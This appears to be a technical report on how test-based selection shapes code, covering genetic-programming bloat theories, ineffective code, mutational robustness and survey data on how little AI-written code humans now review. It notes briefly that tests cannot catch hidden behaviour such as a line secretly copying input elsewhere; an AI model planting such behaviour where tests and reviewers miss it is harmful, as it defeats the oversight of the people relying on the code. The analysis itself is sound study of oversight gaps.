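# What selection by tests does to machine-written code that humans no longer read

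## Code that is kept because it passes tests

Selection by tests means keeping or discarding a program, or a change to one, according to whether it passes a set of tests. Programmers have used tests for decades to catch mistakes in code they wrote and read themselves. In genetic programming, a research field that took shape around 1990, a computer varies programs at random and chooses which ones to breed from based only on their test scores. AI-written software falls between these two cases. People commission it and usually approve it, but often without reading it closely, and the less they read, the more the outcome depends on the tests.

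A test runs a program on a chosen input and checks whether the output is what the programmer wants. For example, a test of a program that should return the largest of three numbers might supply 2, 7 and 4 and check that the program returns 7. A program's test suite is all of its tests, and in most projects a machine runs the suite after every change. A survivor is a program or change that passed the tests and was kept, whether or not it is correct.

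Coding agents now write much of the code that goes through such test suites. A coding agent is a language model (a neural network that produces text, including code) with access to a computer. It edits files, runs commands and tests, and repeats these steps until it marks the task as done.

### Breeding a five-line program

*A Field Guide to Genetic Programming* (Poli, Langdon and McPhee, 2008) describes the basic procedure as a loop. The computer creates a population of random programs from a fixed set of instructions. It runs each program and gives it a fitness score, here the number of tests passed. It then picks parents, with higher-scoring programs more likely to be picked, and makes new programs from them by crossover (joining parts of two parents) and mutation (altering a random part of one). It scores the new programs and picks parents again, until a program is good enough or time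 runs out.

Most systems store programs as trees of nested expressions, but a list of instructions is easier to follow on paper. Take the task of returning the largest of three numbers *a*, *b* and *c*. Every program has five lines. Line 1 is always `m = 0` and line 5 is always `return m`. The computer fills lines 2 to 4 at random from six instructions: `m = a`, `m = b`, `m = c`, and three conditional ones of the form `if a > m: m = a`, which overwrite *m* only with something larger. The suite has four tests: the inputs 7, 2, 4 and 2, 7, 4 and 2, 4, 7 should all give 7, and 5, 5, 1 should give 5. A random starting population might look like this:

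| Program | Line 2 | Line 3 | Line 4 | Returns | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | `m = a` | `if b > m: m = b` | `if a > m: m = a` | larger of *a* and *b* | 3 |
| P2 | `m = b` | `m = a` | `if c > m: m = c` | larger of *a* and *c* | 3 |
| P3 | `if c > m: m = c` | `m = a` | `m = b` | *b* | 2 |
| P4 | `if a > m: m = a` | `m = b` | `m = c` | *c* | 1 |

The commonest way of choosing parents is the tournament. The computer draws a few programs at random and takes the best of them. Only the ranking counts, as Poli and colleagues point out; the size of the lead makes no difference. Suppose P1 beats P4 in one tournament and P2 beats P3 in another. Crossover then takes lines 1 to 3 from P1 and lines 4 and 5 from P2:

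```
m = 0
m = a
if b > m: m = b
if c > m: m = c
return m
```

This child passes all four tests, and it happens to be right for every possible input. It also carries a useless line, since line 2 overwrites the zero from line 1 before anything uses it. (Both parents were cut at the same place here, which keeps the length at five lines. In tree-based systems the computer picks the two cutting points independently, so a child can be longer than either parent.)

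Suppose a mutation changes line 2 from `m = a` to `if a > m: m = a`. The new program still passes all four tests, so the mutation is a neutral change, meaning an edit that doesn't alter any test result. But the program is no longer correct. Given −3, −1 and −2, it returns 0, because none of the three numbers is larger than the zero in line 1.

The toy has only 216 possible programs, since each of three places holds one of six instructions, so all of them can be checked. Twelve pass all four tests. Six of those are correct, and the other six return 0 whenever all three numbers are negative. Because all 12 pass, nothing in the breeding loop favors the correct ones. A fifth test with three negative numbers would remove the wrong ones if someone thought to add it.

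### Programs with identical results

Under a strict rule, a program survives if it passes every test in the suite. Under the graded rule of genetic programming, its odds of becoming a parent depend on how many tests it passes. Both rules use only the program's list of passes and failures, so two programs with the same list have the same prospects, however much they differ otherwise. A property that does not change any test result is therefore not selected for or against.

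Many properties of a program don't affect whether it passes its tests, such as clear variable names, duplicated passages, or a line that secretly copies the input to another computer. Speed matters only if a test has a time limit, and then only up to that limit. What the program does on inputs outside the suite doesn't matter either, and those are nearly all the possible inputs. Three 32-bit integers can take about 8 × 10<sup>28</sup> combinations of values, and the example tests four of them. This report uses "hidden behaviour" to mean anything a program does on inputs or in conditions that its tests never create, whether that behaviour is there by accident (as with the zero for negative numbers) or by design.

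A property can be common even if tests don't select for it. If tests have no bearing on a property, its frequency depends on whatever produces the programs, which is random variation in genetic programming and the language model's tendencies in a coding agent. A property can also spread because it tends to occur with something that the tests do select for.

The principle is also exact only for a single round of selection. When a surviving program is used to produce new versions, a feature that has no effect on its own score may still affect how often the new versions keep that score, and this makes a difference over many generations.

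### Where tests select AI-written code

Tests select AI-written code during model training, while an agent works on a single task, and when changes are merged into a shared codebase.

Developers use reinforcement learning to make a model better at programming. The model produces many attempts at a task, a machine runs tests on them, and the training procedure makes attempts like the passing ones more probable. Hardly anyone keeps the programs themselves, but training leaves the model with a tendency to write programs like those that passed, so the selection acts more on the model than on its code. Over enough attempts, training should strengthen a habit that has no effect on the tests about as often as it weakens it. If the habit happens to correlate with passing, however, training strengthens it as well.

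When an agent works on a task, it writes code, runs the tests, and tries again if any fail. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a large-scale use of this process in early 2026. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. A short script restarted each agent in a fresh session whenever it finished a piece of work. After nearly 2,000 sessions and about $20,000 in fees, the agents had produced a 100,000-line compiler that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

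Carlini put most of the effort into the tests. The checking had to be "nearly perfect", or the agents would solve the wrong problem. When all 16 agents got stuck on the same kernel bug, Carlini used GCC, an established compiler, as a reference. A new test compiled most of the kernel with GCC and only the remaining files with the agents' compiler, so that a failure pointed to those files. The resulting compiler is a survivor in the sense defined above, but the machine code it generates runs less efficiently than the code GCC generates with every optimisation switched off, even though Carlini had put one agent in charge of efficiency. Carlini also warns that with autonomous systems it is easy to see tests pass and assume that the job is done, "when this is rarely the case".

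Merging is the slowest of the three processes and the one most like breeding. A programmer or an agent proposes a set of edits, called a pull request. A machine runs the test suite on it, and if the project accepts the edits, all later changes start from code that includes them. Carlini added such a check late in the compiler project, after new features had begun to break old ones. A repository, which stores a project's code and its history, usually has one main line of descent rather than the competing population used in genetic programming, but over the years thousands of changes go through the same process.

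*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) covers 11,048 closed pull requests by agents in well-known GitHub repositories, of which projects merged 6,774 and rejected 4,274. Tests account for only some of the rejections. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises a hand-labelled sample by Ehsani and colleagues, who traced most rejections to reviewers abandoning the request, duplicates, and failing builds or tests. They also found that projects merged larger changes less often. Whether code is merged therefore depends on maintainers' attention as well as on tests, at least in projects where maintainers review the requests.

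### How much of the code people still read

Code review is the traditional second filter. MIT's *Code Review* (2026), a reading for a course on software construction, defines it as "careful, systematic study of source code" by people other than its author. Someone reading the faulty program above might well notice `m = 0` and wonder about negative numbers. A reader can reject code for properties that no test checks, so the principle about *T* applies fully only to code that nobody reads.

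The volume of code makes careful reading harder. Anthropic stated in its October 2026 filing for a stock-market listing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The average amount of code per engineer per day in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Montoro's report for the news site Infobae, *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), notes that the company does not define a "contribution", which could be a line or a whole set of changes, and does not give the share that goes into use without human edits. The figures therefore show that there is far more code per engineer, but not how much of it a person has looked at.

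In *The Code Nobody Reads*, published in September 2026, Osmani writes that line-by-line reading is going away for a lot of code. Two years earlier, Osmani had advised programmers to review every generated line. Osmani helps build a code-writing tool, an interest the article declares, and says of the work there that "not every line gets a careful human read anymore". Nearly every change gets an automated review, and a person still approves what merges and decides how closely to check it. Osmani also reports that the typical Anthropic engineer merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The filing gives an average for contributed code rather than merged code from a typical engineer, so the two figures can't be read as a trend.

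Most teams still have a person approve the code. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reported in November on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by the trade publisher LeadDev, in which 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. However, 58% of respondents said that they understand the intent of the code but not every detail, and 11% said that they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. For that 11%, human review adds little to the test suite. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, and respondents were describing their own diligence, so they probably read the code less closely than they reported.

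*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence from a mid-sized software firm, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The share of pull requests that the firm labelled as AI-authored rose from almost nothing to about 90%. Each reviewer's load doubled, automated review overtook human review in coverage, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. A reviewer can read a change carefully and still approve it without comment, however, and the rates of reverted changes and later fixes stayed flat. The firm is also hardly typical, because it had set a public target of doubling its output with AI.

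*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent pull requests to open-source projects on GitHub, and some human participation in only about 16%. People may have read some of the code without leaving a record. In repositories that had pull requests from both agents and humans, 29% of the agents' requests had no recorded review, compared with 35% of the humans', and a human took part in reviewing about 30% of each. But about a quarter of the human comments on agents' requests were instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2% of those on humans' requests.

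The trend is also unclear. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent pull requests without any human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the human rate of about 14% by early 2026. This is good evidence against the idea that people simply stop reviewing agents' code. But for 40% of agent pull requests, the only reviewer was the developer who had started the agent, while 22% of human pull requests had no independent reviewer. Agents' code therefore gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

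Code can be unread to different degrees. A few teams have people review none of it. *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) describes one at the software company StrongDM that forbids human code review. Far more often, a person approves a change after reading the description, some of the code, and the line showing that all tests passed.

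## Why programs grow when only tests select them

In the early 1990s, researchers who bred programs by test score noticed that the programs kept getting longer after they had stopped getting better. Poli and colleagues describe the usual pattern: average size stays roughly level for a number of generations and then climbs fast, while the scores do not. Researchers call this growth in program size without a matching gain in fitness "bloat". Growth that improves fitness isn't bloat, and some may be necessary, because runs typically start from small random programs and a program that passes every test may have to be bigger.

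When only tests select programs, their average size usually grows, which is called bloat. This is odd because tests don't reward length, so one would expect the average to drift up and down. *Controlling Bloat* (Silva, 2008) reviews six theories of why programs grow, several of which overlap and could be true together.

### Growth stops when selection stops

Crossover alone does not make programs grow. In tree-based systems, it replaces a branch of one parent with a branch from the other, and on average it removes as much code as it inserts.

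Langdon and Poli (1997), in *Fitness Causes Bloat*, looked at selection instead. They used a standard exercise in which a program steers a simulated ant along a broken trail of food, and the program's fitness depends on how much the ant eats in a limited time. Programs tended to grow only when fitness decided which of them became parents. In a follow-up with the same main title, Langdon and Poli (1997) bred the programs by mutation and again traced the growth to selection, so bloat can't be unique to crossover.

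Tackett had already found that programs grew in proportion to selection pressure (how strongly the procedure favors high scorers) and didn't bloat at all when the search ignored fitness. Silva points out that under all six theories, bloat requires selection for fitness.

### Price's theorem

A theorem that George Price published in 1970, for use in biology, gives the amount of growth that selection causes. Take a population of *N* programs, in which program *i* has size *s<sub>i</sub>* and fitness *f<sub>i</sub>*. Suppose that the computer picks parents in proportion to fitness. Program *i* then fills any given parent slot with probability *f<sub>i</sub>* / (*N* × mean fitness). To get the expected size of a parent, multiply each program's size by this probability and add up the results:

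```
expected parent size = mean(size × fitness) / mean fitness
```

Subtracting the current mean size gives the expected change:

```
change = [mean(size × fitness) − mean size × mean fitness] / mean fitness
       = Cov(size, fitness) / mean fitness
```

The part in square brackets is the covariance of size and fitness. It is positive if larger programs tend to score higher. Since crossover does not change mean size, the formula also gives the expected change in mean size from one generation to the next.

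For example, if three programs have sizes 10, 20 and 30 and fitness 1, 3 and 2, their mean size is 20 and their mean fitness is 2. The products of size and fitness are 10, 60 and 60, which average 43.33. Subtracting 20 × 2 = 40 leaves a covariance of 3.33, and dividing by the mean fitness gives an expected growth in mean size of 1.67. Mean size grows even though the middle-sized program is the fittest, because the smallest program is the least fit.

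The same formula works for tournaments if we replace each program's fitness with its expected number of children. In tournaments of two (drawn with replacement), the three programs win with probabilities 1/9, 5/9 and 3/9, and the expected growth is 2.22. Under a strict pass-or-fail rule, the formula reduces to the average size of the survivors minus the average size of all candidates.

If the edits themselves add more code than they remove, programs can grow even without selection, and the theorem has a second term for this. For crossover, that term is zero on average. Poli and colleagues give an equivalent equation for mean size and note that any theory of bloat has to agree with it. Under this equation, mean size can grow only if selection picks some larger sizes more often than they occur in the population, and some smaller sizes less often.

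However, the theorem doesn't explain why small programs should do worse in a population where nearly every program passes the same tests, and the theories differ on the reason.

### Long programs outnumber short ones

Langdon and Poli argue that programs grow because there are usually many more long programs with a given score than short ones. Late in a run, almost no new program beats the best one so far, and selection discards the worse ones and keeps those that do equally well. A search that isn't biased toward any length will then mostly find long programs.

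The earlier task of returning the largest of three numbers is small enough to check this. The first row of the table is the original example, and the other rows let more lines vary:

| Lines that can vary | Possible programs | Programs that pass | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 216 | 12 | 5.6% |
| 4 | 1,296 | 108 | 8.3% |
| 5 | 7,776 | 732 | 9.4% |
| 6 | 46,656 | 4,572 | 9.8% |

The share of programs that pass levels off at 10%, while the number of possible programs grows sixfold with each extra line. About six million ten-line programs pass. A passing program picked at random from the whole table would have six lines more than 80% of the time.

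The same leveling off occurs in much more general settings. Poli and colleagues report that, beyond a certain length, the fraction of programs that compute any particular function is effectively constant. Proofs establish this for tree-shaped expressions without side effects and for machine code without loops, and experiments support it for many other systems.

The counting argument predicts that bloat should appear whatever kind of random edit produces the new programs, and the mutation study on the ant supports this. It also predicts a limit on how fast programs grow. Langdon, in *Quadratic Bloat in Genetic Programming*, starts from the fact that the depth of a typical random tree is proportional to the square root of its size. If evolved trees look like random ones and get deeper at a steady pace, their size should grow at most with the square of the number of generations.

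Langdon tested this prediction on two tasks, with ten runs of up to 600 generations on each. On a curve-fitting task, the exponent rose from about 1.0 to 1.9, close to the predicted limit of 2. On a logic task, it rose from 1.25 to only 1.5. Langdon attributes the shortfall to generations in which every program had the same fitness. In those generations the covariance is zero, so selection can't make programs larger or smaller.

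One of the curve-fitting runs didn't bloat. In generation 7 it found a high-scoring program of only three nodes (a node is one operation or input in the tree), and copies of that program soon made up about 90% of the population. The counting argument doesn't explain this, since long programs with the same score must have been far more numerous. It makes more sense if a program's spread depends on how reliably its children keep its score.

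### Extra code as protection

The idea that ineffective code protects a program is older, and Langdon traces it to Andrew Singleton. Ineffective code can be removed or changed without altering the program's output on the inputs considered. It doesn't affect the program's own score, but it helps the program's children because random edits that land in it do no harm.

Suppose that 20 of a program's *n* instructions are effective, that each child gets one random edit, and that any edit to an effective instruction breaks the child. A child is then intact with probability 1 − 20/*n*, which is 0.5 for a program of 40 instructions and 0.9 for one of 200. Even if both programs have the same score, a line of descent from the shorter one has about a one in 1,000 chance of being intact after ten generations, compared with about one in three for the longer one.

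A covariance can arise this way among programs that all do equally well. Short parents have more broken children, which tend to be short too, so the average size goes up when selection removes them. But extra code helps less as programs get longer. Going from 200 instructions to 400 raises the chance of a harmless edit only from 0.90 to 0.95.

The protection also depends on how the edits work. In *Quadratic Bloat*, Langdon credits Poli with showing that the protection disappears if every instruction has its own fixed chance of changing. Longer programs then get more edits, but the effective instructions are no safer. With a 2% chance per instruction, all 20 effective instructions stay intact with probability 0.98<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.67, however much other code surrounds them.

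Experiments on protection have had mixed results. Silva reports several in its favor. Soule and Foster changed crossover so that a child entered the population only if it scored strictly better than its parents; otherwise, a parent took its place. This removed the risk of damage, and programs grew much less. Luke objected that this fills the population with copies of old programs, which could delay growth without removing its cause. Soule and Heckendorn (2002) instead added damage by mutating single nodes, and programs grew more. This is better evidence because Luke's objection doesn't apply to it.

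But when Tackett tried a gentler form of crossover, which makes many children from each pair of parents and keeps only the best, growth didn't slow down. Luke's experiment is even harder to reconcile with protection as the main cause. Luke marked all code that could never affect the result, whatever changes it went through, and barred crossover from cutting there. That code could no longer absorb harmful edits, and there was soon much less of it. The trees kept growing anyway, and sometimes grew more, because they filled up with another kind of redundant code, which does run. So growth doesn't need this sort of protection, at least in tree-shaped programs. Silva notes that most of the theory of protection comes from work on programs stored as lists of instructions, where the case for it is stronger.

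Banzhaf and Langdon (2002) simulated counting and protection without using actual programs. As Poli and colleagues describe it, each individual consisted of three numbers: its fitness, the length of its active code and the length of its inactive code. New fitness values came from a bell-shaped distribution, and mutation changed the two lengths without favoring longer or shorter code. The simulated populations behaved as both theories predict, so these few elements are enough to produce bloat, and counting and protection can operate at the same time. The simulation can't be used to measure how much each contributes in real runs, because it leaves out nearly everything about how real programs store and exchange code.

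### Small branches are safer to remove

Soule noticed that crossover might also produce bloat through what researchers call removal bias. In a program tree, everything below an ineffective node is also ineffective, so ineffective branches tend to sit near the tips and to be smaller than average. Crossover can remove such a branch without changing the program's score. The replacement comes from anywhere in the other parent and is, on average, larger, so a harmless exchange might replace 4 nodes with 8. Replacing a large branch with a smaller one is likely to remove something the program needs, and selection then discards the child. Crossover still adds as much code as it removes overall, but the children that survive have gained more than they lost.

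If removal bias is real, programs should still grow when no child can be worse than its parents, as long as equally good children are allowed. Soule tested this, and Silva reports that programs grew substantially, though less than under ordinary crossover. When Soule accepted only strictly better children, which rules out harmless exchanges, growth was minimal. Luke's objection about copied parents applies here too. But average fitness improved faster under the stricter rule than under ordinary crossover, so the copying doesn't seem to have held evolution back.

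Soule and Heckendorn also measured the bias directly. Crossover tended to do more damage when it removed a larger branch, while the size of the inserted branch made little difference. They took this as evidence against the counting argument, often called drift, which doesn't explain this asymmetry. The result is good evidence that removal bias exists, but it doesn't rule out that the number of long programs also contributes.

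Luke proposed a more general version that doesn't rely on ineffective code. Edits deeper in a program's tree tend to change its fitness less. Large parents have an advantage because their trees have deeper places to edit. The least harmful edits also remove the least code, because deep branches are small. On this view, ineffective code is a result of growth, not its cause.

### Crossover produces many tiny programs

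The newest of the six theories starts with how crossover changes the spread of program sizes. In *On the Limiting Distribution of Program Sizes in Tree-based Genetic Programming*, Poli, Langdon and Dignum (2006) ran crossover without any selection on populations of 100,000 programs for 500 generations. In one run, every program started as a tree of exactly 31 nodes. The average size fell only slightly, to 27 nodes, but the programs no longer had similar sizes. The researchers derived a formula that fits the run closely and puts about one program in eight at a single node and 29% at five nodes or fewer. A few very large programs keep the average up.

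According to the theory of crossover bias, programs grow because each round of crossover makes some tiny programs and selection discards them, which raises the average size. A program of one node, for example, can't do much. Suppose that crossover turns three programs of size 20 into programs of size 2, 20 and 38. The average is still 20. If the smallest one fails every test and the other two do equally well, the expected size of the next parents is 29.

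According to Silva, experiments have confirmed some predictions that the other theories don't obviously make. Populations that start with the lopsided distribution bloat more easily than populations created in the usual ways, and smaller populations bloat more slowly. A cap on program size, which many people use to prevent bloat, speeds up growth early in a run because it increases the number of small programs.

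Poli, McPhee and Vanneschi (2008) point out in *The impact of population size on code growth in GP* that the theory implicitly assumes a population large enough to contain programs of all the relevant sizes, and that it doesn't spell out what it means for short programs to be unfit. The theory also can't explain why the ants' programs grew when mutation was producing them.

It does expose a gap in the counting argument, though. Long programs may be far more numerous, but the argument also assumes a search with no length bias, and crossover on its own has a strong one. In the population that averaged 27 nodes, crossover would produce a given one-node program about once in every 16 attempts and a given five-node program about once in 448, while it would almost never produce a given long program twice.

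In 2008 Poli and colleagues wrote that the field still had no single accepted theory of why programs grow. Most of the evidence fits a mixture of the theories, in proportions that depend on how a system stores and edits programs. The theories agree that programs grow because size covaries with success, since the new programs that fail tend to be small.

### Growth over 100,000 generations

McPhee reported on the first 100 generations of one task but later warned that those early generations were not a safe guide to what happens over 3,000 generations. Langdon (2017) let some populations evolve for 100,000 generations in the experiments reported in *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*.

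The task was a six-bit multiplexer. Two of the six input bits form an address, and the program must return whichever of the other four bits the address points to. All 64 possible inputs served as tests, so a program that passes them all is correct. No program can grow by fitting the tests at the expense of other inputs, which makes the task useful for studying bloat on its own. The main runs used populations of 500, tournaments of seven and crossover alone, and they ended when a program reached a million nodes.

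In the first run, generation 312 was the first in which every program had a perfect score. After that, a third of the generations contained only perfect programs, and most of the rest contained one or two faulty ones. This left almost nothing to select, but the programs kept growing for thousands of generations. In generation 400, a typical perfect program had 15,495 instructions, of which 111 affected its output. By the protection formula, one random edit to such a program would miss the effective instructions more than 99% of the time.

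Programs keep growing even when only a few are faulty. Suppose one program in 500 is faulty in each generation and is half the average size. Discarding it raises the average by only 0.1%, but at that rate the average doubles in about 700 generations.

Langdon also examined the children that selection discarded. In a typical run, 6,695 children of two perfect parents were faulty. About half (51%) were smaller than the parent that supplied the root of their tree, and 30% were larger, so damaging crossovers did tend to remove code, as removal bias predicts. But the size of the parents had a much larger effect. In 90% of cases, the parent that supplied the root was itself smaller than average, usually by far more than crossover had removed. In these runs, then, small programs did worse mainly because their children broke more often, as the protection argument predicts.

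The protection formula also suggests where growth should end. If *c* instructions are effective in a program of size *n*, a random crossover hits one of them with probability *c*/*n*. A population of *N* children then contains about *N* × *c*/*n* broken programs per generation, which falls below one when *n* exceeds *N* × *c*. Beyond that size, most generations have no broken programs, so selection has nothing to remove and size drifts at random. If programs drift back to a smaller size, their children start to break again and selection makes them grow. Langdon therefore expected size to settle near *N* × *c*, which in the main runs would be 500 × 497, or about 250,000 nodes.

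To test this, Langdon ran ten populations of only 50 programs each, with no limit on size, and expected growth to end at around 25,000 nodes. All ten bloated, and their largest programs had between 3.6 million and 115 million nodes. They then shrank, and by the end of each run the average size was at most 6% of that run's peak. The median of the average size over all the runs was 42,507 nodes, which is the right order of magnitude for a limit that Langdon calls ragged. The prediction's figure for effective code was a guess, because only two of the populations ever found a perfect program.

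In *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions*, Langdon and Banzhaf (2019) found that the limit doesn't apply everywhere. Their programs had to approximate a curve at 48 points, and fitness was the average error, which can almost always get slightly smaller. In populations of 4,000, all ten runs hit a cap of 15 million nodes, with no sign of growth or improvement stopping. Populations of 48 ran for up to a million generations and produced programs of almost 400 million nodes. In one run with 500 programs, the last improvement came 2,819 generations before the end. After that, an average of only 0.38 programs per generation scored worse than the best, but this was enough to double the average program size.

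The two tasks differ in how many scores are possible. The multiplexer has 65, so a population soon reaches the top score and stays there, whereas a measure of error leaves room for ever smaller improvements. A suite of pass-or-fail tests resembles the multiplexer in this respect, since it also has a fixed number of possible scores. But the multiplexer's limit on program size is very loose. Programs can grow to about *N* times the size of their effective code, which means that 499 out of every 500 instructions could do nothing in a population of 500.

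## Code that has no effect, and faults that never reach the output

The multiplexer's tests covered every possible input, so code that had no effect on their results had no effect at all. Most test suites cover far less, so a line can have no effect on any test result and still change what the program does for its users.

### Kinds of ineffective code

Some code can never run:

```
if x > 5 and x < 3:
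    m = 0
```

No number is both above 5 and below 3, so the program always skips the second line. Code that follows a `return` statement never runs either, because the function has already ended.

Other code runs, but the program discards or cancels the result. The line `m = 0` in the child program bred earlier is an example of a discarded result. Here the second line cancels the first:

```
m = m + k
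m = m - k
```

Discarded results are easier to find than cancelled ones. *An Analysis of the Influence of Noneffective Instructions in Linear Genetic Programming* (2022) calls instructions that are disconnected from the main part of the program "structural introns". In a simple list of instructions, a computer can find them by working backwards from the output and marking each line that supplies a value needed further down. The unmarked lines can be deleted. This method would mark both lines with *k*, because they feed into the output even though the arithmetic makes them useless. No procedure can find every case of this kind, because none can decide for all programs whether two versions are equivalent.

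Finally, some code matters only on inputs outside the tests. Suppose someone adds this line just before `return m` in the correct program for the largest of three numbers:

```
if m < 0: m = 0
```

All four tests have positive answers, so the program passes them with or without the line. A tool that deletes lines and reruns the tests would class the line as ineffective, even though it brings back the wrong answer of 0 for three negative numbers. An untested line can also be useful, like a check for zero before a division in a program whose tests never use a zero divisor. Deleting either line is a neutral change, but deleting the first removes a bug and deleting the second creates one.

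### How much of an evolved program does nothing

Researchers in genetic programming usually call ineffective code "introns", a word they borrowed from genetics. In *Node Preservation and its Effect on Crossover in Cartesian Genetic Programming*, Kocherovsky and Banzhaf (2025) note that early studies found that introns make up most of an evolved program.

Banzhaf and Bakurov (2024), in *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming*, measured the share of ineffective code. They bred tree-structured formulas to predict numbers in five real datasets and recorded the output of every branch on all the training examples. They then replaced each branch with a smaller one wherever the two gave the same outputs. For instance, a 40-node branch that always had the same value as the input *x* would become a single *x*. The trees shrank by a factor of two to three on average, so between half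 and two-thirds of the code was ineffective on the training examples.

A looser version also replaced branches whose outputs were merely close, and it shrank the trees by a factor of 10 to 20. The removed branches did affect the output, and the best programs predicted worse without them, so this larger figure doesn't measure ineffective code. The exact version can also remove code that matters, because two branches that agree on the training examples may differ on other inputs. The best full trees and their exact reductions had nearly the same errors on held-out data, so little of the removed code seems to have mattered there. But those data came from the same five datasets and wouldn't reveal code that responds to unusual inputs.

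The share of code with no effect was far higher in Langdon's long multiplexer runs. In generation 500, only 141 of the 16,831 instructions in a typical program had any effect. These were close together around the root, the node that delivers the program's output. By generation 4,000, the programs had between 843 and 328,723 nodes, but the effective code of the entire population fitted into 721 positions near the root, and almost all the programs shared 82 effective nodes. This core changed little over thousands of generations.

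Thousands of useless instructions surrounded the core, most of them below branches whose value never changes. For example, a branch that computes "*a* and not *a*" is false for every input. Edits inside such a branch do no harm as long as its value stays the same. In the 500 generations after the population first reached a perfect score, 99.6% of children, or about 498 per generation, had changes only below constant branches. On average, fewer than two of these were faulty, compared with 0.8 of the remaining two or so. An edit that reached the core was therefore about 100 times as likely to break the program.

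### Random edits to ordinary software

Programmers don't develop ordinary software by random edits, but researchers can make random edits to it and see how many of them matter. Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2018), in *Software Mutational Robustness*, did this with 22 programs. They defined a program's mutational robustness as the share of random edits that are neutral changes:

```
                         edited versions that compile and pass every test
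mutational robustness = --------------------------------------------------

all edited versions
```

Fourteen of the programs were production software, such as web servers and compression tools. Four came from the Siemens benchmarks, which testing researchers had given thousands of tests per program, and four were short sorting routines. A computer copied, deleted or swapped randomly chosen statements, making one edit per version and at least 200 versions for each kind of edit. It did the same with assembly code, the low-level instructions that a compiler produces. It edited only code that the tests run, because an edit anywhere else would be neutral by default. Source code edits that compiled to the same optimized instructions counted as one.

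On average, 36.8% of the edited versions passed every test. The lowest figure for any program was 21.2%.

This doesn't mean a third of ordinary code is useless, because an edit can be neutral even when every line it touches is effective. Quicksort, a standard sorting method, splits a list in two and sorts each part. Swapping the two sorting steps is neutral because their order makes no difference, but the program needs both.

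The figure could also be high because the tests are too weak to detect the damage. To check this, Schulte and colleagues compared programs with different kinds of test suites. The sorting routines, whose tests run every instruction, had an average robustness of 26.7%. The Siemens programs averaged 29.8%. The production programs, whose tests run well under half of the code on average, averaged 43.7%. The researchers consider this relatively little variation, and the lowest scores in the three groups are almost identical, at 21% to 22%. But the production programs averaged 14 to 17 percentage points higher than the other two groups, as one would expect if weak tests inflated their scores.

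When they replaced the tests for one sorting routine with a check that it ran without crashing, its mutational robustness was 84.8%, compared with about a quarter under the proper tests. For an audio encoder, 22.1% of the edits to its assembly code were neutral under a suite of 10 tests, and 72.3% were neutral under a different suite of 40. The larger suite ran more of the code, but perhaps it checked the results less strictly. Mutational robustness therefore depends on the tests as well as the program. The most trustworthy figure is the one for the fully tested sorting routines, where about a quarter of the edits were neutral.

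Schulte and colleagues also read 35 neutral versions of one sorting routine, and all 35 still sorted correctly. Twelve printed different spacing, ten changed internal variables without consequence, and six did redundant work. The other seven had small differences, such as an unnecessary condition. This is convincing evidence that neutral versions still work for a 34-line program whose correct behavior is easy to state. It is much weaker evidence for a web server with 11 tests, where nobody checked the neutral versions by hand.

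Some neutral edits change what a program does outside its tests. Schulte and colleagues planted five bugs in each of 11 programs and then generated 5,000 neutral versions of each program, without using any test that could detect the bugs. In eight of the programs, at least one neutral version passed a held-out test for one of the bugs, so the edit had repaired or bypassed that bug. They were looking for repairs and did not report how many neutral versions had acquired new faults.

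Neutral edits can also accumulate. The researchers started with a sorting routine of fewer than 200 instructions and applied random edits one after another, keeping only versions that passed the tests. After 250 edits, the programs had grown on average, and a larger share of further edits was neutral, much as in evolved populations. When the researchers barred any version longer than the original, the share of neutral edits still rose a little, so growth was not the only cause of the increase.

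### How a wrong value becomes right again

An edit can also go unnoticed because a wrong value inside the program turns back into the right one before it reaches the output. Researchers call this failed disruption propagation. For a test to reveal a fault, it must run the faulty code, the code must produce a wrong value, and the error must reach a point that the test checks.

*Dissipative Polynomials* (Langdon, Petke and Clark, 2021) traces the effect to a loss of information. If an addition gives 100, the inputs might have been 99 and 1, or 98 and 2, and you can't tell which from the result. Adding two 32-bit numbers takes in up to 64 bits of information and outputs at most 32. Nearly all computer operations lose information this way because they map many inputs to the same output. If a correct value and a faulty one map to the same output, the error doesn't affect anything computed from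 that output alone.

Take this expression, where `//` divides and drops the remainder, `min` picks the smaller of two numbers and `max` picks the larger:

```
max(min(3 * ((x + 3) // 10), 12), 5) // 5
```

Suppose the programmer typed `x + 4` instead of `x + 3`, and *x* can be any whole number from 0 to 99. The table shows three inputs from the innermost operation outwards, with the correct value first and the faulty one second. The last column shows how many of the 100 possible inputs still have a wrong value after each step.

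| Operation | *x* = 50 | *x* = 76 | *x* = 36 | Inputs with a wrong value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| add 3 (by mistake, 4) | 53, 54 | 79, 80 | 39, 40 | 100 |
| divide by 10 | 5, 5 | 7, 8 | 3, 4 | 10 |
| multiply by 3 | 15, 15 | 21, 24 | 9, 12 | 10 |
| limit to at most 12 | 12, 12 | 12, 12 | 9, 12 | 4 |
| raise to at least 5 | 12, 12 | 12, 12 | 9, 12 | 3 |
| divide by 5 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 1, 2 | 1 |

Multiplying by 3 hides nothing, because different numbers stay different. Every other step after the first gives the same result for some different values, so by the end the mistake shows only when *x* is 36. Twenty different inputs chosen at random have a one in five chance of including 36. With twenty such inputs, a test of the value after the division by 10 would catch the mistake with about 90% probability. A test of the first step would catch it with any single input.

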